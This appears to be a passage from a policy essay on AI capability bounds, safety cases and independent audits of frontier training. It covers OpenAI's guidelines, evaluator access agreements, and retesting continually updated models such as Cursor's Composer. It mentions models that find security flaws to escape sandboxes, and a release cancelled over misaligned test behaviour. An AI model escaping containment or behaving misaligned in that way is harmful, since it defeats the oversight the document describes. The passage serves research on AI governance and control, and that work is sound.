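*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, with structured documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run, though it describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

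Under OpenAI's guidelines, as described in 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team looks for gaps in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check whether the case is valid. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also keep transcripts of agents' activity in write-once storage to protect them from later editing. The guidelines cover RL training but not deployment.

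OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's main concern is whether its alignment training, containment and monitoring will keep a model under control. Showing that they will requires a bound on the model's capability, because a sandbox that holds one model may not hold another that is better at finding security flaws. The document doesn't explain how to calculate that bound.

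*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes a broader system in which independent auditors would get secure access to non-public information and check developers' claims about safety and security. It defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the developer. The hypothetical audit above would give fairly weak assurance, because the auditor took the checkpoints and the description of the recipe on trust. Hashed records and hardware logs would make the auditor harder to deceive.

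Outside evaluators have begun to get more of this access. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it in September 2026. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, and can sample relevant checkpoints, attempts from training and testing, and monitoring records. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings.

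METR's access includes several of the records in the table, and its agreement allows elicitation experiments. But the agreed purpose is to find misaligned behaviour, not to set an upper limit on capability. An evaluator could use similar access to set that limit if OpenAI agreed to a wider scope.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because they are short pilots and limit whom the evaluators can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired object that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide information. Apollo has negotiated some protection against this. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A capability bound would need the same rule, since readers can't judge a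 bound if they don't know which tests the auditor was unable to run.

### When a bound expires

More RL, a new scaffold or a larger budget can each invalidate a capability bound, even if the product's name and base model stay the same. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its behaviour in internal tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a news report that the company hopes to do more RL on the same base model for future releases. An auditor who had bounded GPT-6.1 Astra's capability would have to run new tests on those releases.

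Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. It must also revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. This rule suits occasional releases, but it is much harder to apply when models are trained continually.

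Cursor can release an improved version of Composer as often as every five hours. In each cycle, it collects responses from users, turns them into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new checkpoint. METR hoped that a small team could complete a thorough elicitation within a month, but Cursor could release more than 140 new versions in that time.

Cursor tests each checkpoint for significant regressions before release. An auditor maintaining an upper limit on capability also needs to test for improvements, including in skills that Cursor has no commercial reason to test. A gain of 0.2 percentage points on a hacking score would probably go undetected between one version and the next, but 34 such gains would add almost 7 points. The auditor should therefore compare each new version with the last fully audited one rather than with the previous version.

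Frequent testing creates false alarms too. If a quick test wrongly reports an increase 5% of the time, 34 tests a week will produce one or two false alarms on average. The auditor could respond to an alarm with a larger test on new tasks, and repeat the full audit only if the larger test confirms the increase. Meanwhile, the developer could keep serving the last audited version for sensitive uses.

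For continually updated models, a bound has to come with a schedule of tests and a rule for what happens when a test fails. OpenAI's guidelines have a similar rule for safety cases. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a case, such as a new security flaw, the developer should immediately start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run. For a capability bound, the trigger could be a score above the stated limit, a new tool or a larger token budget. A developer can check automatically for changes in its own tools and budgets, but it may not hear about a better scaffold built by someone else, so the bound also needs a fixed expiry date.
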